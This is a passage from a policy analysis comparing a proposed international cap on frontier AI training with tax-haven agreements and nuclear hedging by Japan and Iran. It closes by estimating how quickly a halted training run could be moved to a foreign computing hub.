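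Later work shows that a haven's signing an agreement has little effect if its government does not enforce the rules. In *Lost in Information*, Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023) used Norwegian records of individual bank transfers from 41 havens. They compared accounts in one haven whose registered owner was in another, such as a Swiss account belonging to a Panamanian company, with accounts whose owner was in the same haven as the bank. Evaders had long used the first arrangement, and the new standard exposed it.

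After reporting began, transfers to Norway from the exposed accounts rose by up to 73% where the haven enforced the standard strictly, but did not rise where enforcement was weak. In a separate international sample, automatic exchange cut deposits in havens by 26% on average, and the fall was almost twice as large when the country receiving the information had a highly digitized tax administration as when it did not. Richer countries can afford better enforcement, so some of these differences could have other causes, but the results held when Alstadsæter and colleagues left out the largest economies.

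For 2022, governments automatically exchanged information on more than 123 million accounts containing almost €12 trillion, according to *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025). Using data from five countries, the paper estimates that the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) may cover up to 70% of the financial wealth that households keep offshore. The true share could be lower because some countries count joint accounts more than once. Wealth still escapes reporting through exempt types of company, purchased citizenship, careless banks and the United States.

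This record is more encouraging than the one from 2009, and it suggests what to look for in a training agreement. Inspectors who could visit a data center only after documenting a suspicion about a particular run would have much the same problem as the tax authorities that had to name a taxpayer first. The number of signatories would also be a poor measure of progress, because twenty countries without large clusters could join and change very little, and a single major hub that signed but never inspected its data centers could leave the main way around the agreement open.

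### Why the last haven is the hardest to close

Tax havens compete with one another, so closing one can make the others richer. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models this effect with one government and two havens. The government can pay havens to stop hiding money, either by negotiating with them one after the other or by making a joint offer that pays only if both accept.

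Each haven has some loyal clients, who might prefer it for its language, location or laws. Other clients are mobile and choose the cheaper haven. Let h₁ and h₂ be the loyal wealth in the larger and smaller haven, m the mobile wealth, and r the tax rate on wealth at home, which is also the most a haven can charge. The havens' incomes are then:

- larger haven, with both open: h₁r
- smaller haven, with both open: h₁r × (h₂ + m) ÷ (h₁ + m)
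- either haven, if it is the only one left: (its own loyal wealth + m) × r

Suppose the tax is 1% of wealth a year. Loyal clients keep $200 billion in haven A and $100 billion in haven B, and another $300 billion is mobile.

Haven A can always charge its loyal clients the full 1% and earn $2 billion. It will never charge less than 0.4%, because below that it would earn less than $2 billion even if it attracted all the mobile money. Haven B can therefore charge just under 0.4%, attract $400 billion and earn about $1.6 billion. In the full model both havens vary their fees unpredictably, but their average incomes are the same. If A closes, B has no competitor and can charge 1% on the same $400 billion, earning $4 billion.

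A haven will close only if it receives at least as much as it would earn by staying open. The government therefore has to pay the following amounts each year:

| Approach (invented example) | Payment to A | Payment to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint offer to both | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| A first, then B | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| B first, then A | $5.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.6 billion |

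Closing both havens would bring in $6 billion of tax. The government would keep $2.4 billion of that if it made the havens a joint offer, but nothing if it bought out A and then B. The joint offer is cheaper because neither haven can hope to be the last one open. Stopping after closing A would be worse than doing nothing. The government would pay A $2 billion to recover $2 billion of tax, and clients would pay B $4 billion in fees, more than the $3.6 billion both havens earned before.

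Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that governments should seek one agreement with all the havens. If that is impossible, they should start with the strongest haven, which is also the cheaper order in the example. Early successes are a poor guide to how hard it will be to close the remaining havens, because the first havens to close give up the least income.

The model assumes, mainly to keep the mathematics simple, that governments buy havens out. In reality they also threaten sanctions, which can cost the haven much more than they cost the governments imposing them. A severe enough threat could force the last remaining haven to close, even if it were very profitable.

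A haven's ability to resist such threats depends partly on what its clients expect. Konrad and Stolper (2016), in *Buckling under pressure*, point out that a haven has more reason to hold out if it already has a lot of foreign money, but investors will bring their money only if they think it will hold out. A haven can therefore give in because its clients expected it to, even if the business would have been worth defending. In the model, the haven gives up once outside pressure passes a certain level, which is higher when taxes abroad are higher or when evaders who confess face only light penalties.

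Events since then fit the theory fairly well. Konrad and Stolper noted that Switzerland and more than 100 other jurisdictions had committed to automatic exchange, although bank secrecy had been part of Switzerland's national identity. A single standard with many members was much closer to a joint offer than the 2009 treaties were. The most important country outside it was the United States, which had little reason to fear sanctions from the rest.

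### From bank deposits to AI chips

Money is much easier to move than computing capacity. A depositor can transfer it at short notice, and a bank can accept a large deposit without building anything. A computing hub needs electricity, buildings, and chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. A country could not become a computing haven just by changing its laws, so new havens would probably appear more slowly than Laffitte's findings on tax might suggest. Owners could ship existing machines abroad, as some Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021, but they would still need a site with enough electricity to run them.

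The training run itself is easier to move, like a bank deposit, because its files are digital and a developer can rent chips that are already running. The shortage of chips would prevent the leading developers from moving all their work abroad. But a single run of 10^26 FLOP would take one cluster a month, using only about 3% of the computing capacity outside the United States and China.

A developer would also need the haven for much less time. A tax evader usually wants secrecy for years, so the risk that the haven will eventually give in is a deterrent. The developer in this example needs only a month and could then take the finished model elsewhere. Governments rarely act that fast. The treaties that Johannesen and Zucman studied typically took nine to fifteen months to come into force after signature, long enough for one such cluster to complete nine to fifteen runs of 10^26 FLOP, one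 after another.

However, a hub might be easier to win over than a tax haven. Its ordinary business would be legal under a cap, because most customers want to run existing models or train small ones. The host would lose only the extra income from prohibited runs if it joined, and it might lose access to new chips if it refused. A country whose banks rely on secrecy has more to lose from joining and depends less on foreign equipment.

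That extra income could still become very large if only one suitable hub remained. Elsayyad and Konrad's two havens cannot charge more than the tax their clients would otherwise pay. A hub could charge up to what the run is worth to the developer, which could be billions of dollars if the model would put the developer ahead of competitors obeying the cap. A government that secretly sponsored the run might pay even more. The case for bringing in the main havens together, or at least starting with the largest, therefore seems to apply to computing hubs too.

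Finding out who is responsible would be difficult with computing hubs, as it is with tax havens. Almost a quarter of the deposits in tax havens were registered to owners in other havens, which Johannesen and Zucman take as a sign that shell companies were common. A large data center is much harder to hide than a bank account, but an inspector who can see the building may not know who is renting the chips or what the chips are computing. A developer could rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary, just as a depositor can use a company in Panama.

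The tax studies can't be used to estimate what share of training would move abroad under a cap. Many evaders left their money where it was after 2009, probably because they thought detection was unlikely. A developer under an effective cap could not carry on as before and would have to stop or go abroad. Very few developers are capable of the largest runs, so one company's decision could matter more than any average.

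Tax agreements and an AI agreement differ most in what counts as success. A tax agreement that reduces evasion by a quarter still brings in useful revenue. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence anywhere, so a single run could defeat it. Suppose developers attempt ten dangerous runs abroad and the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

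This calculation would be too pessimistic if governments had the more modest aim of gaining time to develop safety measures, since stopping nine runs out of ten could slow progress considerably. A run slightly above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose would also add little danger, because some freely available models already exceed it. The risk would come from a much larger run, or from a smaller one using better algorithms.

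## What nuclear fuel-cycle hedging shows about host states

A government might want a large computing campus so that it could train a powerful AI model itself if it ever needed one, rather than to earn income from foreign clients as tax havens do. This is a form of hedging, which means building a lawful capability that its owner could quickly turn to a forbidden use, without having decided to do so. The best-known examples come from nuclear energy, where the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs.

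### One technology with two uses

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge makes only a small difference, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. They can use the same machines to enrich the uranium further and make bomb material.

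Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They assign a value V(x) to uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235, and calculate the work from the quantities in kilograms:

- V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))
- work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

The next table applies these formulas to a plant that starts with natural uranium and discards waste containing 0.3% uranium-235.

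| Enrichment reached | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 60% | 97% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because the plant has to remove so much uranium-238. A country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already done two-thirds of the work of making bomb material.

Plutonium is a second route. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates chemically from the spent fuel. Operators can mix the separated plutonium into new fuel, called MOX, but it could also go into a weapon. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that 1,000 kilograms of spent fuel can yield about 100 kilograms of MOX and 130 kilograms of reprocessed uranium fuel.

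The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had tested one before 1967. The other members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments disagree about whether the right includes them. In practice, a member may do both under inspection. It may also leave the treaty with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

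A member can therefore shorten its breakout time without breaking any rule. Breakout time is the time it would need to get from its permitted position to a bomb, though analysts usually count only the time needed to make enough material for one weapon. The IAEA sets that amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Turning the material into a working weapon would take more time.

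### Why most hedgers stop short

In the 1960s many officials expected dozens of countries to have nuclear weapons before long. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite tried to explain why this had not happened. Some governments had abandoned weapons programs, but others had settled for keeping the option open, a strategy he called nuclear hedging. A hedging state can produce, or at least appears able to produce, a weapon with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years. Levite gave the United States much of the credit for creating a political climate that discouraged countries from going further.

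Later researchers use the word latency for the capability itself, whatever the government's intentions. A country can acquire latency by accident, through an energy program that made commercial sense when it began. About 30 countries have operated an enrichment or reprocessing facility, including small laboratories, and ten have built nuclear weapons. Most countries with some latency therefore never built weapons, although many had only small facilities and some were under heavy American pressure to stop.

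A state's intentions are hard to establish, even in hindsight. Levite (2019) urges researchers to consider other explanations for activity that looks like weapons work, and warns that good studies of nuclear reversal depend on high-quality primary data. Governments rarely publish their reasons for keeping the option to build nuclear weapons.

### Japan

Japan enriches uranium and has spent decades building a commercial reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) calls Japan the clearest example of nuclear latency. All of the country's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards (Cabinet Office of Japan, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026), and Japanese law limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

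Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the industry association JAIF. Of this, 9.9 tonnes were in Japan and 34.5 tonnes were in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese spent fuel. The domestic stock would be enough for about 1,200 bombs at 8 kilograms each, although some of it is already in fuel and would need further separation.

It is unclear how far Japan planned this position. Foreign ministry officials wrote in an internal policy paper in 1969 that the country should keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. But Japan also had commercial reasons to reprocess. It has little uranium of its own and hoped to fuel a new type of reactor with plutonium. That project failed, and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority now lists the project's Monju reactor as under decommissioning. It lists the Rokkasho reprocessing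 plant, originally due to open in 1997, as still under construction.

Japan's government publishes its plutonium holdings every year to reassure other countries. It also has a policy of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 it has promised to reduce the stockpile, as the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) restated in March. The total has barely changed in the past year, because bringing home about 1.3 tonnes as reactor fuel did not reduce the amount Japan owned.

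Decades of inspections have not stopped China's government from treating Japan's nuclear capability as a threat. In March 2026 China's military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described Japan's plutonium stockpile as "astonishing" and enough for about 5,500 warheads (EurAsian Times, 2026). That figure is roughly right for the full 44.4 tonnes, but about four-fifths of the plutonium was in Europe.

### Iran's breakout time

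Iran's position is different because it hid much of its early nuclear work. The IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organized weapons program until 2003 (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*), while Iran says its program has always been peaceful. Since 2003 it has enriched uranium openly at some sites and disclosed others late.

In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, stockpile only about 200 kilograms of it and use 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Those machines could do about 4,500 units of separative work a year, assuming 0.9 units each. Starting with the permitted stock and adding natural uranium, Iran would have needed about 4,400 units to make enough 90% uranium for one bomb. Its breakout time was therefore about a year, as American negotiators had wanted, up from two or three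 months before the deal.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran could make enough 90% uranium for one bomb from about 49 kilograms of this with only 62 units of work, if it left 20% uranium as waste. The 5,060 old centrifuges could in principle do that in five days. Iran had many more centrifuges than that, some of them better, and American intelligence put its breakout time at probably less than a week. Rearranging the centrifuges could have added some time.

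Inspections also became less useful as the breakout time fell. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) gives the agency's goal as detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. That leaves plenty of time to respond if a country needs a year to break out, but an inspector who comes once a month could miss a breakout that takes a week.

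Iran had meanwhile restricted what inspectors could see. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives them broader access to sites and information. Most countries must also share the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it, but Iran returned to an older rule that normally requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. In June 2022 it removed the equipment used to monitor its compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was producing and will not be able to reconstruct the record (IAEA, 2025).

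### What inspectors can still account for

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left Iran by the end of the month. Both countries attacked again starting on February 28, 2026. According to the IAEA's June report, the 2025 attacks affected seven facilities that had contained declared nuclear material, while 13 others were undamaged.

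Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, thought the stock of uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived the first campaign. Inspectors had previously verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, but they cannot say how much remains or where it is. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February the agency had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite images, and Iran had refused its request to inspect the tunnels.

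Inspectors know even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on November 13 that the agency had still not inspected the plant and did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material.

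Inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites has not recovered. In the spring of 2026 they visited only the Bushehr power station, in early June. Iran gave them no access to any nuclear facility in the following reporting period, according to a joint Western statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that on November 19 Western governments were still pressing Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

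The September statement also describes the agency board's delay in reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. The board found Iran in violation of its inspection agreement in June 2025, which should have led to a report, but it put the report off at five successive meetings to give Iran more time. In September 2026, France, Germany, Britain and the United States asked the board to stop waiting.

The attacks badly damaged Iran's sites but left it unclear whether Iran could still build a bomb. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to 10 bombs after further processing. Specialists quoted in Ynet's Hebrew edition said Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year. Both claims are hard to check without inspections.

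Hedging has worked out much worse for Iran than for Japan. Iran's capability brought sanctions and then two military campaigns, without the protection that a finished weapon might have offered. Some Iranian officials have concluded that hedging was a mistake. Ali Shamkhani, a former defense minister, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes a shift from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity, in which uncertainty about what Iran still has may itself deter its enemies.

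Japan's alliance with the United States and its open accounting of its nuclear material probably explain more of the difference than its technology does, since it has far more bomb-usable material. A computing hub with similar alliances might also keep a large capability for decades without provoking an attack. Two countries are too few to show how often that would happen.

### The Khan network

Iran developed its first centrifuges with designs and parts bought from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home with him. Pakistan had not signed the NPT. Khan built its enrichment program with parts from European suppliers, then began selling to other countries.

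The sales began with a deal with Iran in 1987 and continued until 2003. North Korea and Libya were also customers. As European governments tightened their export controls, the network shifted more of its equipment manufacturing and sales to countries with weaker rules, which was a form of leakage.

Dubai was the trading center, where companies received goods from several countries and shipped them on, concealing the final customer from the manufacturers. In Malaysia, a factory near Kuala Lumpur made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya under a contract arranged by B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai. The company that owned the factory said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this. A supplier that never sees the complete machine can mistake making its components for ordinary engineering work.

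American and British intelligence services eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya, and officials found centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory on board. Libya gave up its weapons program that December and handed over documents about its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

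Malaysia and the UAE, which includes Dubai, were both parties to the NPT, and neither government had decided to help anyone build a bomb, but their export laws were weak. The UAE passed a broad export control law in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010. Since July 2025, Malaysia has used its law to require permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. The chip smuggling described earlier resembles the Khan network more closely than offshore training does, because in smuggling, as in the Khan network, intermediaries carry restricted equipment to the customer.

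Libya's experience also shows the limits of buying equipment. It spent years and tens of millions of dollars on the network but never enriched uranium on a useful scale, partly because it lacked people who could assemble and run the machines. A small country that bought AI chips might have a similar problem, but a leading developer that moved to a foreign hub would bring its own engineers and code.

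### A hedging host and a haven

A host that hedges wants an option for itself, and it can benefit even if nobody ever trains a prohibited model there. A haven earns money only if foreign developers use it. The two might have identical data centers, but an observer could look for differences in who controls the models and who pays for the computation. A hedger would also train its own engineers, collect data and make sure it could run the site without foreign help, all of which a haven could leave to its customers.

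The distinction affects how other governments should respond. A hedging host might join a training cap and accept inspectors, as Japan did with the NPT, because it can keep its chips and the lawful income from them. A haven has to stay out of the cap or avoid enforcing it. Other governments could reassure a hedger by guaranteeing its access to AI models or promising to defend it, but these promises would do little to win over a haven.

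Ward-Jackson and McBride already recommend a version of hedging for AI. They argue that Europe needs "AI latency", the capacity to build a good enough model quickly if the United States or another supplier cuts off access. They think a fully independent European industry would be unaffordable, at an estimated $300 billion over a decade. Under their proposal, willing countries would instead adapt models that anyone can download, share computing capacity and datasets, keep skilled engineers together, and practice switching between suppliers. The countries would also agree in advance on what kind of crisis would lead them to build a full-scale model.

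This plan is about security of supply and does not assume a training cap. But the same staff and clusters could produce a prohibited model if an agreement broke down, and a European government might regard that as insurance. The American or Chinese government would find it hard to tell whether the program was only insurance or preparation to build such a model. The trigger would be especially sensitive, because a cut in chip or model exports, imposed to make a country join the cap, might be the crisis that activated its program.

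A hedging host could also become a haven later, if a new government wanted the money or a developer offered the current one enough to change its mind. Khan's career is a warning, because he first built a nuclear capability for Pakistan and then sold it abroad. Pakistan's government denied authorizing the sales, and historians still debate how much senior officers knew, but other governments had to deal with the consequences either way.

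Hedging is harder for a state that hosts foreign-owned computing hubs than it was for Japan, whose utilities own their plutonium. A host government could seize American-owned chips in a crisis, but it would still need passwords, software and staff to run the cluster. A locally owned and staffed cluster is therefore stronger evidence that the host could use the chips itself than a larger campus rented to Microsoft or OpenAI.

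The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would allow less hedging than the NPT does. Members would normally refuse to send AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any country outside the treaty. Even a member could buy chipmaking equipment only after an assessment of the risk that it would withdraw. The NPT has no comparable test, although nuclear suppliers have adopted their own restrictions on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

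### Breakout times for computing hubs

A hub's breakout time depends mainly on whether a suitable cluster is already running. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country outside an agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. The fastest large AI data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months.

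| Starting position | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Iran at the limits of the 2015 deal | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About a year |
| Iran in mid-2025 | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Probably less than a week |
| Host with chips but no data center | A site ready for a large run | 4 to 12 months |
| Host with 100,000 H100s running | A training run of 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |

Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, a month more than the NPT requires, to match the fastest construction time. That would give other members time to respond if the country leaving still had to build a campus, but a country with a finished one could complete several training runs in that time. The host would also need code, data and skilled staff, and the times in the table don't include getting these.

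AI inspections would have to be faster than nuclear ones. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* provides for continuous checks of chip use at declared sites and requires states to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Members would update their chip registers only every 90 days, so the registers alone would give little warning.

Breakout time could also shrink while everyone obeyed the rules. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Neither improves its models during the pause, but both keep adding chips, and total computing capacity doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that started after two years of compliance would need only 5.7 months.

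The shorter the time, the more monitoring the two countries need. Suppose monitoring would produce m findings a month, on average, if one country cheated, and the other has w months in which a finding would still be useful. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country values mutual compliance at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the race, so cheating does not pay if:

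2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, or a 32% chance of detection. Compliance is worth 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring costs 27 for each unit of m, so neither country will pay for m above about 0.056. The agreement therefore holds only if w, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months.

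Gan chose these values for illustration, and they do not predict how long a real agreement would last. The result also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the leader in the example waited out the three-year pause and then restarted, it would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. The model has only two countries, but a third-country hub that kept buying chips would create the same problem, even if it never ran a prohibited computation.

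The 2015 Iran deal limited centrifuges and uranium stocks as well as the level of enrichment. A training cap that limited only the size of runs would resemble a nuclear deal that let Iran install unlimited centrifuges as long as it made only reactor fuel.

### Where the comparison fails

AI chips have many more everyday uses than enrichment plants. Iran's large enrichment program looked suspicious partly because the country's only nuclear power station already received fuel from Russia. A campus with 100,000 chips could have thousands of ordinary customers, so its size alone would reveal little about the host's plans.

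The option also loses value faster. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while newer AI chips soon make older ones uncompetitive. If the world's computing capacity doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a campus that bought nothing new would have a sixteenth of its original share after two years. A host would have to keep buying chips to stay near the frontier. Old chips would still run at the same speed, however, so they could break a fixed FLOP limit as quickly as before, and better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable.

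Nuclear material leaves physical evidence. In early 2023, inspectors sampling Iran's Fordow plant found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the declared level. A training run leaves no such residue in the building, and an operator can delete the records. A model with a trillion parameters at 16-bit precision takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Unlike a stock of uranium, the model can also be copied to several countries.

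The first limit of the nuclear analogy in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* is that thresholds are hard to observe. Governments may not know how close a rival is to a dangerous capability, or agree on where the danger begins. A FLOP limit gives them a definite line, but inspectors can check it reliably only if they have access while the chips are running. The draft agreement from *If Anyone Builds It* includes methods such as measuring power, heat and network traffic, and repeating declared computations to see whether the results match. A country outside the agreement would have no obligation to permit any of them.

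## How fast a halted training run could move abroad

A hub with 100,000 H100s could complete a large training run in a month or two, but a foreign developer would first have to move its model, data and software there and get access to the chips. Suppose the American or Chinese government orders a developer to stop a run with 2 × 10^26 FLOP left. The model has a trillion parameters, and the developer wants to finish training it on 100,000 H100-equivalents in a country outside the agreement.

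| Step | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the checkpoint | 21 minutes to 1.5 days | Calculation |
| Copy the training data | 3 hours to 12 days | Calculation |
| Obtain the chips | No wait to 2 years or more | Recent leases and construction projects |
| Adapt the software | Days to months | Estimate with little direct evidence |
| Set up staff and operations | Days to weeks | A few reported cases |
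| Finish the run | 58 days | Calculation |

Several steps can overlap. For example, engineers could adapt the software while they wait for chips. The wait for chips varies far more than the length of any other step, so it largely determines when the developer could finish. All these times assume that the home government fails to block the move, though it would probably try.

### Copying the checkpoint and data

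A checkpoint from the middle of a run is much larger than the finished model's 2 terabytes, because the developer also needs a record of how the parameters have been changing. A common setup keeps 16 bytes for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to adjust it next
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages based on past gradients

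The whole training state is therefore about 16 terabytes, or 128 terabits. Transferring it would take about 21 minutes at 100 gigabits a second, or about 36 hours at 1 gigabit a second. Real connections rarely run at full speed, but the developer could send 2 terabytes less by leaving out the gradients and recalculating them later.

The remaining training data could be larger than the checkpoint. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token, 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cover about 33 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes each, they would fill 133 terabytes and take 3 hours to send at 100 gigabits a second, or 12 days at 1 gigabit a second.

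Even the slower connection would hardly delay the restart. The cluster would take 58 days to work through the data and would need to receive an average of only 0.2 gigabits a second, so the developer could start training on the first part and send the rest as needed. Images and video take up more space than text and might need a faster connection.

Some developers have moved their data by hand. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) in *The Wall Street Journal*. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of data for training a model, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gave the figure as 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in total. The smaller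 total is more plausible because it means each drive held about 1.3 terabytes, an ordinary amount.

The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. If each contained eight H100s, the usual number, the servers could pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need almost seven years to reach the 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the example. So a small team can move the data for a training run, but the largest runs need far more chips than this company had rented.

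### How long the rest of the run would take

At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about 58 days to complete the remaining 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 250,000, roughly what the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power, would need 23 days. Finishing the run would take 117 days with 50,000 H100s and 19 months with 10,000.

A developer might therefore choose to wait for a larger cluster. If it could get 10,000 chips immediately or 100,000 in six months, it would finish almost a year earlier by waiting. If it could get 50,000 immediately, waiting for 100,000 would be faster only if they arrived within about 58 days. It could also start on the smaller cluster and move later, since each move requires only copying the checkpoint again.

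### A developer that already rents the hub

The delay would be shortest if the developer already had 100,000 suitable chips abroad, because it would only have to stop their current work. If those chips were running models for customers, the developer could move that work to the similar cluster at home that the halt order had freed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still allow companies to run existing models. The developer could then use the foreign chips for training, and might not need to rent more.

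If the foreign site already had the same type of chip and a copy of the software, the developer could plausibly restart the run within a day to two weeks. The run would then finish about two months after the order to halt.

A much smaller run wouldn't require an existing lease. Cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips with almost no wait, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Google Cloud has taken reservations six hours to three days ahead. A thousand H100s could exceed the draft agreement's limit in about a month, although they would need 16 years to finish the run in the example.

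### Taking over an occupied hub

If other customers were using the hub, the developer would have to wait for them to leave. A recent American deal gives some idea of how quickly a developer can move into an existing site. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built before it became part of SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to get more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". SpaceX's prospectus described a larger deal that included chips at a second site, with capacity increasing through May and June.

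A takeover in one or two months is therefore realistic, but this one was unusually easy. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk said his company had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic also linked the new capacity to higher usage limits for its customers. Serving customers needs less coordination between chips than a large training run, so the developer in the example might need longer to prepare the site.

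Contracts could make an eviction much slower. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors about their agreements. As of June, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, they had expanded the deal, and neither could give notice until fixed periods ended in January and March 2027. If another developer had wanted the chips in early December 2026, SpaceX could not, under the contracts, have removed Anthropic from some of them until April and from the rest until the end of May, about four to six months later.

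The hub's owner could pay its customers to leave sooner, or the host government could order them out. A government that had secretly sponsored the run might do so within days. But breaking contracts with customers would cost money and attract attention, and if the customers were large American companies, the US government would soon hear about it.

The developer might also find an unused cluster. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new customers for early 2027 at around $5 per chip per hour, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory. At that price, finishing the run on 50,000 H200s would cost about $700 million, less than a quarter of what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX each month once all its capacity is available.

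SpaceX's data centers are in the United States, so the halted developer could not use these chips. But servers have become easier to rent more generally. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* say some startups rented too much. New American restrictions on Chinese customers may also leave data centers in Southeast Asia short of tenants. Shortages can return quickly, and if a cap took effect during one, a developer would have fewer clusters to move into.

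### Building a new site

A developer that could not rent enough chips would need a new data center, which would take much longer. Matching 100,000 H100s would require about 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 80 megawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large site at about $30 billion a gigawatt, so this one would cost about $2.4 billion.

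| Project | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Over 100,000 H100s | 122 days |
| Colossus 2 | First 200 megawatts | 6 months |
| Clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI | Large training cluster | About 15 months |
| Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts, if on schedule | About 19 months from announcement |
| Large American campuses | 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |

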